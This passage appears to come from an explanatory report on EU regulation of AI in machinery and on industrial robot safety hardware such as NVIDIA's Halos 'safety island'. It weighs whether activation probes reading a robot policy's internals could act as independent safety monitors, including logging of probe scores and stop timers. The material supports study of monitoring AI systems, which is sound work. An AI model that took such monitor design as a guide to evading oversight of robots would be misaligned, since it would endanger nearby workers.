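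IBF Solutions reports that manufacturers' associations have asked to postpone the rules on self-evolving systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, kept the January 2027 date but changed how the rules for AI apply to machines. Manufacturers no longer have to apply most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can use standards recognised under the AI Act.

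The amendment also changes the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which now depends partly on what the maker intends. A probe sold to prevent injuries meets the definition, but one sold just to reduce failed grasps meets it only if a malfunction would endanger health and safety. In Northern Ireland, where the Machinery Regulation also applies, the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) includes the UK government's view that relatively few machines are currently likely to count as high-risk.

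If a robot's control system does count as self-evolving, it must not take the robot beyond its "defined task and movement space". This is hard to reconcile with a VLA sold to follow any instruction. A software safety system must also record data on its safety-related decisions, and the maker must keep that data for a year. For a probe, this would probably mean storing at least the scores, thresholds and alarms. A separate rule requires a log of safety software versions to be kept for five years after each upload, which would include updates to the probe.

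### What industry builds

Industrial safety systems mostly keep the safety function separate from the network that controls the robot. *Mint* reports that humanoids from Agility already work in a car-parts factory, but inside a Plexiglas cage. The report also covers Fort Robotics, whose controllers combine data from several sources, such as cameras around the workspace, so that a robot can respond to a person's position and pose.

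NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics is a more elaborate example. NVIDIA says its IGX Thor computer contains a "safety island" that is physically isolated from the processors running the AI and has its own power, clocks and connections. The company describes the island as capable of SIL 3 and says that more than 22,000 safety mechanisms check the chip for faults. One version of the software also runs the AI and the safety-critical functions in separate virtual machines. Another design uses cameras around the worksite, which can cover areas that a robot's own cameras can't.

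This hardware could solve part of the independence problem, because the safety island could run the timer that stops the arm when a probe's scores are out of date. But the island's SIL 3 rating does not measure how often a neural network recognises a hand. NVIDIA says the inspection companies TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland have confirmed that its systems comply with safety standards, but it gives no miss rates for detecting people. It also says it leads the groups responsible for IEC 61508 and ISO/IEC TS 22440, so it has influence over the standards its products will have to meet.

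NVIDIA's description of Halos doesn't mention activation probes. Agility plans to use Halos in its system for detecting people, which is a different task from reading a policy's activations. No robot maker appears to have announced a product that uses an activation probe as a safety function, although companies rarely publish details of their monitors.
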